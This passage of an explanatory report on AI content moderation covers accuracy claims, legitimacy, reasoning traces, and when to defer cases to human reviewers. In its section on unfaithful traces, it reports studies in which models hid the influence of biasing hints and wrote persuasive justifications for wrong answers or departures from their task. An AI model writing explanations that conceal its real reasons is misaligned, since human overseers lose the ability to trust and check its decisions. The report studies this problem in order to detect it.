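Meta also hasn't said how many posts it tested, how it chose them, or how many were in each language and policy area. Some of the early results it published in March used different measures. For adult sexual solicitation, the AI caught twice as much violating content as review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. For impersonation, Meta said that user reports about the most impersonated celebrities had fallen by over 80%. That drop doesn't measure how often the system was right, though it may well mean there were fewer impostors.

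Meta's employees give a much less favourable account. Several told *The Guardian* in November that the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. One called the situation "really a mess". They described "skeleton teams", though later reports differ on how many staff remain. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams have two-thirds or even half of their former staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) says that layoffs cut some by half or two-thirds. An employee also said that users with complicated cases now find it much harder to reach anyone who can help. heise online reports criticism inside Meta that the company has too few measures of how the models perform. Meta rejects this criticism.

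The employees are anonymous and give no error rates, and they are more likely to hear about a moderation system's mistakes than its correct decisions. But their account and Meta's figures could both be accurate, as these invented test results show.

| | Posts tested | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000 | 450 | 360 |
| Other languages | 1,000 | 50 | 75 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 435 |

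Here the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more outside English. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Without separate results for each language, nobody outside the company can tell how well the systems work in Turkish or Swahili.

The number of decisions also matters. If an AI's error rate is 13% lower than that of the people it replaced, but it makes 15% more decisions, the total number of mistakes stays about the same. Any larger increase in decisions would leave more people with wrongly removed posts, even though the AI was more accurate.

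Outside monitoring can't yet settle who was right. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times as many per month. But the group can record only the cases it hears about, and its totals don't show how many takedowns were mistaken or whether AI made the decisions.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. But *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that the Act doesn't properly specify what "accuracy" means. A platform might meet the requirement by publishing a percentage without saying how it determined which decisions were correct, and readers would learn very little from that figure.

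### Accuracy or legitimacy

Huang argues that for some posts, it is a mistake to look for a correct answer. Tests of moderation AI usually treat human decisions as the truth, but people disagree, and in contested cases nobody has a neutral way to choose whose decision should count. Judges also disagree about speech. By Huang's count, 26 of the 43 free speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided in the twenty years to June 2024 had dissenting opinions. Huang adds that a single perfect standard would be undesirable even if a platform could build one, because it would impose one set of values on users from very different cultures.

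The argument depends on a distinction between easy cases, which have clear answers, and hard ones. Missing context can make a case hard. Many Americans read "William is such a Cheesehead" as an affectionate remark about a Green Bay Packers fan, but a Dutch reader may recognise a wartime slur. A vague rule or a conflict between two rules can also make a case hard. When Facebook removed the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, its rule against child nudity conflicted with the value of showing people a historic event. It later restored the picture. The wording of a rule can also conflict with its purpose or with a higher principle, as in the "cowardly bot" case.

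For easy cases, Huang wants decisions to be accurate, fast and transparent. For hard ones, a platform should give good reasons and let users take part, for example by commenting or appealing. Reasons and participation help make decisions legitimate, meaning that people have grounds to accept them even when they lose. In Huang's view, platforms need this legitimacy because they hold great power over speech that voters never gave them. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) adopts the same division, with models automating easy cases and supplying reasons to human experts in hard ones.

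Huang is surely right that a single accuracy figure can hide unfairness. A system could be right 99.99% of the time and still treat people badly if most of its errors affected gay users or racial minorities. Huang's advice against replacing ordinary reviewers with language models on easy cases has held up less well. Huang gave that advice largely because the models were slow and expensive, and Pinterest now reports that its model labels content faster and far more cheaply than people do.

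Many cases are hard only because the policy lacks detail. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, many cases that looked like clashes of values under a short definition of hate speech had clear answers under detailed guidelines. The "Cheesehead" post might also become easy once reviewers knew who wrote it and for whom. A platform that accepted such cases as inherently contested would have little reason to improve its rules or give its reviewers more context.

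Somebody also has to decide which cases are hard, and a platform with embarrassing error figures has a motive to count too many. Huang suggests using a model's uncertainty, or disagreement between a model and a person, as a sign that a case is hard. Disagreement alone is a poor sign. On Reddit, the comments that volunteers restored after a bot had removed them tended to be unusually clear, and calling them hard would excuse the bot's plain mistakes as differences of judgement.

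Good reasons and a fair hearing also matter less to someone whose post the rules plainly allowed. Huang would accept this, since accuracy remains the main test for easy cases. The dispute is over how many cases remain hard once everyone has the same context and a complete policy. Some will, since pairs of people in the experiment disagreed roughly 6% of the time even with detailed guidelines, and longer guidelines cannot settle whether the guidelines are fair.

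A platform can look for these cases by giving five trained reviewers the full policy and context and having them decide separately. If they split three to two, an AI that sides with the two hasn't clearly made an error, and it is better to ask Huang's questions about reasons and participation. If all five would keep a post that the AI removed, the platform should count the removal as a mistake, however sensitive the subject.

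## Reading explanations and reasoning traces

If five trained reviewers would all keep a post that an AI removed, the platform has a mistake to fix but may not know what to change. The AI may have misread the post, applied the wrong rule, or not had access to the thread it was posted in. The quickest way to narrow this down is to read whatever explanations the AI and the moderator left.

### Five kinds of explanation

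Suppose a beekeeper in the gardening community writes, "Whoever sprayed near my hives last night, I'm coming round with the smoker." A bee smoker puffs cool smoke to calm bees. Software removes the post and a volunteer restores it. Depending on the software, the record might contain any of the first four explanations below, along with the volunteer's own.

| Explanation | What the record might contain |
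|---|---|
| A filter's matched word | "smoke", from a list meant to stop tobacco sales |
| A highlighted phrase | "coming round with the smoker" |
| A cited policy clause | Rule 2, credible threats of violence |
| A reasoning trace | "The writer is angry with a particular person and plans to arrive with something that burns..." |
| A moderator's stated reason | "It's a bee smoker. Restored." |

Of these, only the matched word is certain to have caused the decision, because a filter only looks for words. A volunteer who sees the word knows immediately which list to edit.

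A highlighted phrase is weaker evidence, because a model may pick out a phrase that looks incriminating when something else in the post led to the decision. One way to find out is to delete the phrase and run the model again. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) checks whether explanations of hate speech decisions state a clear conclusion, quote phrases that affected the decision, identify the group under attack, and are consistent. Many models don't give explanations. *TRACE* (2026) tested guard models, which screen what people ask chatbots and what the chatbots reply, and only three of them explained their judgements.

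A policy-reading model can also cite the rule it applied. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes three levels of detail: only a 0 or 1, a label for the rule, or rule numbers with a rationale of a sentence or two. Cited rules would help show when a model reaches the right verdict under the wrong part of a policy, a problem Zhang and colleagues found. But a rule number alone doesn't show that the model mistook a beekeeping tool for a weapon.

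A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its decision, though people also use the term for a short justification given with the decision. The model gpt-oss-safeguard can produce both, in separate channels. The longer text may include interpretations of the post that the model rejected, which the short justification usually omits.

There is often no moderator's explanation to compare with the model's. Most comments in the Reddit logs that Alipour and colleagues studied had no usable reason. When moderators pick a reason from a menu, they may choose the closest option rather than their real reason. A platform that wants to compare explanations should ask its moderators for a rule and one sentence, just as it asks the model.

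### Comparing two explanations

Suppose the model's rationale for removing the beekeeper's post was, "The writer intends to confront a neighbour with an object that could burn them." The volunteer's full note reads, "It's a bee smoker. She'll go and shout at him. Restored, and I've asked her to keep it civil." Sorting both explanations by meaning, rule, seriousness and remedy gives this comparison:

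| | Model | Volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | She will bring something to burn him with | She will bring a beekeeping tool and shout |
| Rule | Credible threats of violence | Civility |
| Seriousness | Serious enough to count as credible | A bit rude |
| Remedy | Remove the post | Restore it and send a private message |

The model and the volunteer differ in every row, but the last three differences may all follow from the first. The community can check this by adding a sentence to the prompt explaining what a bee smoker is and running the model again, preferably several times, since verdicts sometimes change even when the prompt doesn't.

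If the model now keeps the post, the dispute was about meaning, and a short glossary of gardening terms might prevent similar disputes. If it still removes the post because turning up angry at someone's home is threatening enough, the dispute is about seriousness, and the policy needs an example of what counts as credible. If it switches to the civility rule but still removes the post, the only remaining dispute is about the remedy. A community that had seen only the cited rules might have rewritten its rule on threats, even though that rule wasn't the problem.

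The same method works on the volunteer. Someone could ask her whether she would have removed the post if the beekeeper had promised to bring a petrol can. If she would, she and the model probably agree about threats and disagree only about smokers.

Sometimes a model's explanation doesn't support its verdict. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) recommend checking whether a trace applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from the trace. They found guard models whose traces described a harm but ended in "safe", and others whose traces supported allowing the content but ended in "unsafe". Training on traces that passed both checks reduced these contradictions. If the trace for the beekeeper's post had correctly described the smoker and concluded that there was no threat, but the model had removed the post anyway, rewriting the policy would be unlikely to help.

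### How moderation models learn to reason

gpt-oss-safeguard is an open version of an approach that OpenAI first developed for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. The company trained that tool with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. OpenAI rewarded it for matching human experts' correct judgements about how a policy applied.

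In the tests in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), a model received several policies at once and had to label each text correctly under all of them. Safety Reasoner succeeded on 52.2% of the texts and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model on 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model it is based on. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard alongside *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

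OpenAI put no direct training pressure on gpt-oss-safeguard's traces so that people could study how the model reasons. But this also means the traces can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt. A moderator who reads about an exception in a trace needs to check that the policy contains it.

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Meta's researchers trained the reasoning traces of open models with seven and eight billion parameters, using moderation tasks from the company's own platforms. When they rewarded only a correct final answer, the explanations before each "true" or "false" verdict shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50. Factual errors also fell, largely because shorter explanations contained fewer facts to get wrong. The models increasingly wrote rationales to fit the correct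 label.

The researchers blame the lack of any way to verify the steps in between. A programmer can run code through a compiler, but no equivalent exists for an argument about hate speech. They therefore combined four rewards with equal weights:

R = ¼ R_accuracy + ¼ R_format + ¼ R_length + ¼ R_rubric

The model gets an accuracy reward for the right answer, a format reward for laying out its reasoning and answer as instructed, and a length reward for staying within a target range. For the rubric reward, another language model or a human annotator checks the trace against a list of questions. In a profile-matching task, for example, one question is whether the reasoning compares the two profile pictures correctly.

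The following F1 scores are for two models on one of the tasks.

| Rewards | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy, format and length | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| All four | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Adding the rubric improved both models, but the result is promising, not settled, because the intervals around these scores overlap. For Qwen 3 8B, the interval was 0.38 to 0.60 without the rubric and 0.51 to 0.71 with it. Whoever scores the rubric also sees only the text, so this training could produce explanations that read better without being truer.

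It is unclear whether writing a trace improves the decision. OpenAI's user guide recommends asking for rationales partly because the model then reasons more carefully, but it gives no figures. For *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained two versions of the same small language model on 127,465 examples of chatbot conversations, one to write its reasoning before the verdict and the other to give only the verdict. Their F1 scores were 81.35 and 81.42 out of 100, so the reasoning made no measurable difference. Na expects reasoning to help more with policies that take several steps to apply, as many platform policies do.

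### Trace length and difficult cases

The length of a reasoning trace is informative even if no one reads the trace. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) compared how long people took to make moderation decisions with the length of models' reasoning traces for the same decisions.

Davidson used 210,000 synthetic posts that resembled screenshots from X. They varied in which slur they contained, if any, and in swearing, topic, replies, likes and the user's apparent race and gender. Each of 1,854 American adults saw 15 pairs of posts with X's hate speech policy, and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break the policy. The earlier study of simulated posts had already used these choices, and the new study adds the participants' response times. Six reasoning models then judged the same pairs.

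When only one post in a pair contains a racist slur, the slur usually decides the choice. Pairs in which both posts contain the same slur were harder because the choice has to depend on something else. People took 31% longer over these pairs than over others, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more. The middle four percentages below follow from Davidson's regression estimates.

| Model | Extra reasoning when slurs matched | Correlation with people's times, single pairs | Correlation, pairs grouped by slurs |
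|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51% | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| o3 | 107% | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 142% | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Kimi-VL 16B | 194% | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Grok 4 | 222% | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 306% | 0.18 | 0.91 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that response times and trace lengths had a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship. The correlations for single pairs are low partly because one person's response time is a poor measure of difficulty. People read at different speeds, and some get distracted. Even after Davidson adjusted for each person's usual speed and for practice, the features of the posts explained only 6.6% of the variation in response times. A predictor that captured the separate effect of every feature would therefore reach a correlation of only √0.066, or about 0.26.

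Averaging removes most of this noise. The slurs can combine in 28 ways, with about 967 pairs for each combination, so one distracted person hardly affects a group's average. When Davidson put pairs into random groups of the same size instead, each model's average correlation stayed between 0.14 and 0.19. The high correlations therefore depend on grouping pairs that are hard for the same reason.

A platform could use trace length to find that its model and its moderators both struggle with reclaimed slurs, and then write better guidance on them. A single long trace is much weaker evidence that a particular post is hard. People took 26% to 39% longer on the fifth of pairs with the longest traces than on the fifth with the shortest, but the correlations were so low that many pairs with long traces must have been quick for the person who judged them. The study can't show how well trace length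 would predict a pair's average difficulty, because only one person judged each pair.

Davidson's main results concern effort. People and models could find the same cases hard but still choose differently, so a supplementary analysis compares their choices. Overall, the models picked the same post as the person in 68.5% to 80.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Agreement was 75% to 95% on the fifth of pairs with the shortest reasoning traces and 51% to 63% on the fifth with the longest. The lower agreement doesn't show that the models were wrong, because the task had no correct answers and a second person might have disagreed with the first just as often.

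### What Gemini considered when the slurs matched

Davidson and two assistants also coded 200 summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces, half of them for pairs with the same slur. Google did not provide the full traces. The summaries mentioned the posts' topics in 95% of the same-slur cases and 78% of the others. They also mentioned replies, likes and the users' race more often when the slurs matched, but the difference for race was only borderline significant.

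In one pair of posts containing the same racial slur, a white woman used it against film executives and a Black woman used it to praise a basketball play. Gemini chose the first post, and its summary described the second use as possibly reclaimed. In another pair, both posts used a racial slur as an insult, and Gemini chose the one with 26 likes and a supportive reply over the one with two likes.

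X's policy, as the study quotes it, doesn't mention likes. But Davidson's prompt asked the models which post to prioritise for manual review, while the human participants had to choose the post more likely to break the policy. Gemini therefore had a better reason than the participants to consider how many people a post had reached.

Both posts in a third pair used the same mild insult, one about baseball players and the other about a basketball team's management. According to the summary, neither post broke the policy, and Gemini chose post B because it had to choose one and B had more engagement. Anyone who saw only the answer "B" might have concluded that Gemini had classified the post as hateful.

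### When a trace leaves out the real reason

An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual reasons for the decision. In the summary for the sports posts, Gemini considered whether the users' names, Jamal and Scott, mattered and decided that they didn't. The names may indeed have had no effect, but the summary doesn't prove that. Davidson acknowledges that such reasons could be rationalisations after the fact.

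Gemma 4 and Kimi-VL chose the first post in 61% and 66% of pairs, compared with 49% for people, so the order of the posts evidently influenced these two models. Davidson didn't systematically analyse their reasoning traces, but post order would be an unlikely reason to find in them.

Researchers often test whether a reasoning trace is faithful by adding something to the prompt that could influence the answer, then checking whether the trace mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews experiments of this kind, including one in which Turpin and colleagues biased prompts towards wrong answers and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed justifications for the wrong answers that almost never mentioned the influence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study of reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in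 which faithfulness was as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. In moderation, a similar hint might be a note in the prompt that a filter has already flagged the post. A model could follow the filter and then write a persuasive argument about the post's tone.

A trace can also mislead by giving sensible reasons for doing the wrong task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to a source when their task required it. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's traces on one set of sources, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it, while DeepSeek-V3 was usually faithful. A moderation model could likewise write a responsible-looking argument about harm when the policy in its prompt allows the post, and a reader without that policy wouldn't notice the mistake.

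Na studied a model built for moderation, although it moderated chatbot conversations rather than social media posts. When Na had the model write new traces for the same inputs, the majority verdict changed on only 5.08% of the inputs. Na also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to recognise a "harmful" verdict at the end of a trace. The probe's confidence was about 0.67 both near the beginning of the trace and at the end. Na concludes that the model's verdict was fixed before it wrote the reasoning.

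The stable verdicts don't prove this on their own, because ten sound arguments about a plainly threatening post should all end in removal. A stricter test is to damage the trace and see whether the verdict changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that ran this test on Claude models and found that how much the answer depended on the trace varied substantially between tasks. The probe is better evidence that the verdict came first, but 0.67 is some way from certainty, and the result may not apply to much larger models working through long policies.

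Some systems write an explanation only when someone asks for one. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents a guard model that identifies the offending words without writing out its reasoning, and can reconstruct a trace later. The reconstructed traces scored between 0.83 and 0.89 for similarity to the traces of its teacher model, where 1 means the same meaning. They are therefore plausible explanations, but their resemblance to another model's reasoning is weak evidence of how the guard model reached its verdict.

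### Using traces with care

Even Na, whose results are unfavourable to traces, sees value in a rationale that people can audit. Many statements in a trace are easy to check, whatever caused the decision. If a trace claims that the beekeeper named her neighbour, a moderator can read the post and see that she didn't. Such errors are worth collecting, though they don't always mean that the verdict was wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes models that made a mistake partway through a trace, corrected it without saying so, and reached the right answer.

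Checking for an influence that a trace doesn't mention requires an experiment. A platform that suspects users' names affect its model's decisions could swap the names on several hundred posts, change nothing else, and count how many verdicts change.

Several traces for the same post are often more useful than one. Meta's researchers found that once a trace has stated its conclusion, the model's probability for the final answer tends to be close to 0 or 1, so a doubtful case can look certain. They therefore averaged the probabilities from several traces. If four traces for the beekeeper's post gave probabilities of violation of 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.03, the average would be about 0.74. On one task, averaging raised recall by 0.03 to 0.05 with precision held at 90%, and using more than four traces added little. The fourth trace might also contain the volunteer's reading of the post. *Consensus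 is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) extends the comparison to traces from several models with different instructions, and uses it to decide how to handle a case.

Traces can also reveal gaps in a policy. If many traces mention likes, as Gemini's summaries did, but the policy doesn't, whoever writes the policy should decide whether a post's reach ought to matter. This is worth deciding even if likes never changed a verdict by the model, because human moderators can see them too.

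## Choosing which cases a person should see

No large platform has enough moderators to read every post, let alone compare several traces for each one. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's 2023 figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer each month. Software has to decide nearly all of them, so the platform must choose which few a person should see.

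### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a post breaks the policy with probability p, and any wrong decision costs c. Keeping the post up costs pc on average and removing it costs (1 − p)c, so the better automatic action costs

c × min(p, 1 − p)

A review costs r for the moderator's time. If the moderator errs with probability e, it costs another ec on average. A person should therefore see the post when

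r + ec < c × min(p, 1 − p)

If a wrong decision costs 10, a review costs 1 and moderators never err, people should review the posts with p between 0.1 and 0.9. If moderators err 10% of the time, a review costs 2 on average, counting their mistakes, and the range narrows to between 0.2 and 0.8. The tomato post, which scored 0.86, is therefore worth reviewing only if moderators are accurate enough. Removing it automatically would cost 1.4 on average, which is more than a review by moderators who never err but less than one by moderators who err 10% of the time. If moderators erred 40% of the time, no post would be worth reviewing.

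Different mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Suppose missing a real threat is 40 times as bad as using a moderator's time for one review, and wrongly removing a post is 10 times as bad. Moderators who never make mistakes should then review every post that the AI gives between a 2.5% and 90% chance of being a real threat. That includes a post with a 5% chance, even though that score looks safe.

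Moderators may also err far more often on the hardest posts than they do on average. If they err on 40% of the posts with p near 0.5, reviewing one costs 5, the same as letting the software guess. Their time is better spent on a post with p at 0.8 that any moderator would judge correctly, because automatic removal costs 2 and the review costs 1.

### Overconfident scores

The rule requires calibrated scores, meaning that about 80% of the posts with a score of 0.8 break the policy. Suppose a model gives a group of posts a score of 0.95, but only 75% of them break it. The platform skips the review because it calculates an expected loss of 0.5 per post from automatic removal. The true expected loss is 2.5, which is higher than that of a review even with moderators who err 10% of the time.

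Language models tend to be overconfident in this way. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose open models on about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets, roughly half of them harmful, and all six were overconfident. Hu then applied temperature scaling, which divides the log odds of every score by a constant T:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = (1 / T) × log(p / (1 − p))

The value of T that best fitted the known answers ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, depending on the model. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.85 with the lowest value and 0.62 with the highest, so a post that had seemed almost certain would fall inside the band of 0.1 to 0.9. The correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. A platform would have to fit T to its own posts, because violations are much rarer on most platforms than in Hu's test.

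Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so a platform that can review only the half of its posts on which the model is least confident will choose the same posts with or without it. A platform can use well-calibrated scores to estimate how many mistakes to expect, but the scores may not show which posts the model got wrong. When Hu set aside each model's least confident half, Gemma 2 9B's error rate on the rest was 8.4%, compared with 17.3% on all items. OLMo 2 7B had the lowest calibration error of the five models in the main ranking, but its error rate fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%.

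Hu also compared three measures of confidence. For all six models, the probability that the model assigned to its chosen answer was best at ranking likely mistakes. Confidence ratings that the models generated on a scale of 1 to 10 were better calibrated but ranked mistakes less well. Agreement among five sampled answers was a weaker signal. The ratings are still useful when a company hides the probabilities, as OpenAI does for GPT-5.4 mini.

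### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is the general problem of training a system to recognise which decisions it should leave to a person. (In conditional delegation, which Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, studied in content moderation, people specify in advance where to trust the model.)

Early systems often sent moderators the posts with the highest toxicity scores. This can waste reviews, because a model is usually right about a post it scores at 0.99. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared this with sending the posts whose scores were closest to 0.5. They trained classifiers on Wikipedia discussions and tested them on a million comments from news sites. For a fixed number of reviews, choosing by uncertainty consistently gave better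 results.

They also derived a simple formula for the accuracy of the whole system:

accuracy with review = model accuracy + α × review efficiency

Here α is the share of posts that people review, and review efficiency is the share of reviewed posts that the model would have got wrong. If a model is 90% accurate and people review a tenth of the posts, a review efficiency of 40% raises accuracy to 94%. The formula assumes that reviewers are always right and that all mistakes matter equally. A platform concerned mainly with violent threats might still have good reason to have people review the highest-scoring posts first.

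Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second, much simpler model to predict when a language-model moderator was wrong. The second model used the moderator's answer probabilities, its stated confidence, and two special answers, one for missing evidence and one for a policy that didn't cover the case. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and using cases the policy didn't cover to improve the policy. Most of the team work for Zefr, and one of their two test sets was the 1,500 videos the company had used to compare models with professional reviewers.

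With GPT-4o-mini on a set of text posts, this method escalated 148 cases, compared with 331 for the best simple confidence cut-off. Bachar and colleagues report that the cost fell from $132 to $38. Reviewing nothing would have cost $127.

Those savings are overstated because the cost formula counts each caught mistake twice. A caught mistake adds nothing to the total, and the formula also subtracts the full cost of a mistake as a credit. The published accuracy scores imply that the method caught about 105 of GPT-4o-mini's 150 mistakes, each of which cost about $0.85. Without the credit, the total is about $127, the same as reviewing nothing. The simple cut-off would have cost about $231, so the new method chose cases much better, but reviewing them saved almost nothing.

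Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of a mistake, so even a perfect reviewer is worth using only when the model's probability of error is above about 64%. A platform with cheaper reviews or costlier mistakes could save a lot with the same method.

On the videos, results improved clearly for some models but little or not at all for Qwen and Llama. Asking the models to reason before answering made them more confident and worsened their calibration, so Bachar and colleagues left reasoning out of the reported results.

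### When the queue is full

A fixed review band doesn't adjust to the number of posts already waiting. During a surge of borderline posts on a Saturday night, a harmful post may stay up for hours before anyone reviews it. On a quiet morning, the same band leaves moderators idle while the software makes mistakes on posts just outside it. In the earlier example, if a busy queue adds 1.5 to the cost of each review, perfect moderators should see only posts between 0.25 and 0.75.

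Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that adjusts to the queue. The system sends a post for review if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

where r is now the harm per period that the better automatic action can be expected to cause, ℓ is the number of periods for which people will keep viewing the post, and Q is the number of similar posts already waiting. The weight β sets how much harm justifies a longer queue.

Their simulation had two types of post, each with a lifetime of 500 periods. The first type was usually harmless, and its r works out to about 0.08. The second had a nearly even chance of being harmful, and its r works out to about 0.35. With a β of 0.03, the system would send a post of the first type to a reviewer only if at most one post was waiting, and a post of the second type only if at most five were.

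In the simulation, about 0.6 posts arrived per period, but the moderators could review only 0.45 at full strength and 0.1 when most of them were away. The queue-aware rule performed close to an idealised benchmark throughout. Five rules that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to changes in staffing.

As the review queue grows, a platform should also accept AI decisions that are less likely to be right. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that can answer questions itself or send them to experts. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. If experts replied immediately, the AI should send them any question it has less than a 75% chance of answering correctly. In the main experiments, the experts complete a review in only 35% of rounds, so the cut-off is at most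 about 69% even when the queue is empty, and it falls as the queue grows.

All of this work assumes that reviewers are perfect, but they get tired. If moderators' error rate rises from 5% to 20% during a shift, the band in the basic example should shrink from 0.15–0.85 to 0.3–0.7. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models how a person's accuracy changes with the amount of work they have already done, and sets lower and upper limits on their workload. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers experts whose accuracy and availability change, including some who drift between perfect accuracy and guessing. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a system that learns what each person or model is good at while keeping their workloads within long-run limits. These methods could suit a moderation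 team well, but they need regular evidence of each moderator's accuracy.

### Learning only from reviewed posts

The system also learns from moderators' decisions, but only on the posts it sends them. If a classifier wrongly learns that a new kind of scam is harmless, it may stop sending examples to moderators and never get the labels that would correct the mistake.

Lykouris and Weng show this in another simulation. One type of post is harmful half the time and has a long lifetime. The other is harmful 95% of the time but has a lifetime a tenth as long. A common learning strategy filled the queue with posts of the first type, so reviewers never saw the second type and the system never learned that almost all of those posts should come down. Lykouris and Weng solve this by reserving one priority place in the queue for a post whose label would improve future decisions.

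Saketos and colleagues instead have the system assume that the AI is less reliable than the evidence so far suggests, until enough reviews show otherwise, so more questions go to the experts early on. The alternative is to trust a confidence score from the start, such as the agreement among a model's 20 sampled answers. On a set of medical questions, that agreement was a poor indicator of whether the model was right, and treating it as a calibrated probability led to 20 to 65 times as much excess cost as the best learning method. On maths questions, where agreement was more informative, this worked fairly well.

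A moderation team can get some of the same protection by reviewing a small random sample of the posts that its software handles alone. The blind double review described earlier would provide such a sample.

### Comparing the reasons of five AI moderators

All these methods depend on knowing how likely the AI is to be wrong. Another approach is to check whether several AI moderators reach different verdicts on the same case. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, argue that the moderators' reasons matter as well as their verdicts.

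The method gives each post to five copies of the same model, each prompted to emphasise a different concern: preventing harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each copy returns a verdict of "keep" or "remove" with a written justification.

An embedding model then converts each justification into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two justifications is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the method averages this over every pair:

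S = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ sim(rᵢ, rⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

Here rᵢ is the justification from copy i and N is the number of copies. Five copies make ten pairs. Agreement on the verdict is the share of copies in the majority:

q = (number of copies that gave the more common verdict) / N

The justifications count as similar if S is at least 0.72. The verdicts count as the same if q is at least 0.80, meaning at least four of the five copies agree. These two tests produce four states. Wawer and Chudziak propose automating the decision when the copies reach the same verdict for similar reasons. They think a person is most needed when the copies give similar reasons but reach different verdicts, because this may indicate a conflict of values.

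*When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, an earlier version of the work that Wawer and Chudziak presented at a 2026 workshop, describes a post complaining that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying everything "we built". The copies concerned with harm and community norms chose to remove it, and the other three chose to keep it. Their justifications had an average similarity of 0.78, so the post counted as having similar reasons and different verdicts. Human annotators had also disagreed strongly about it. The copies may have weighed safety and free expression differently, but they also lacked the thread, which might have shown who "these people" were.

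### The 1,000-post test

Both versions used posts from Measuring Hate Speech, a public collection that keeps each annotator's ratings. The workshop version used 600 posts and the model DeepSeek-V3, and the later one used 1,000 posts and GPT-5.4 Nano. Human disagreement is the spread of the annotators' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| State | Posts, workshop | Human disagreement, workshop | Posts, later test | Human disagreement, later test |
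|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different reasons, same verdict | 131 | 0.36 | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar reasons, same verdict | 23 | 0.67 | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different reasons, different verdicts | 361 | 0.76 | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar reasons, different verdicts | 85 | 0.81 | 127 | 0.81 |

In the later test, Wawer and Chudziak compared how well the four-state method and six others identified the quarter of posts with the most human disagreement. They used AUROC, which the jury study also used for toxicity classifiers. Here it is the probability that a method ranks a highly contested post above a less contested one.

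| Signal | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy's stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Agreement among ten answers from one copy | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Split in the five copies' votes | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Variation in meaning across ten answers | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Difference between the five justifications | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Four states | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Supervised model | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The four-state method did better than any other method that had no training on human disagreement, but its AUROC was only 0.04 higher than that of simply measuring how much the justifications differed. Its correlation with human disagreement was 0.41, compared with 0.38 for the simpler measure. The supervised model had only 200 training posts and might well improve with more. The four-state method also used some human labels, since Wawer and Chudziak chose its similarity threshold by F1 on a separate set of 200 posts.

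The result held with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and MiniMax M3, where the four states again scored 0.07 to 0.09 higher in F1 than the difference between justifications. The advantage disappeared when the five prompts were identical, so the method depends on giving the copies different concerns. It also requires five model calls per post.

### Too many disagreements

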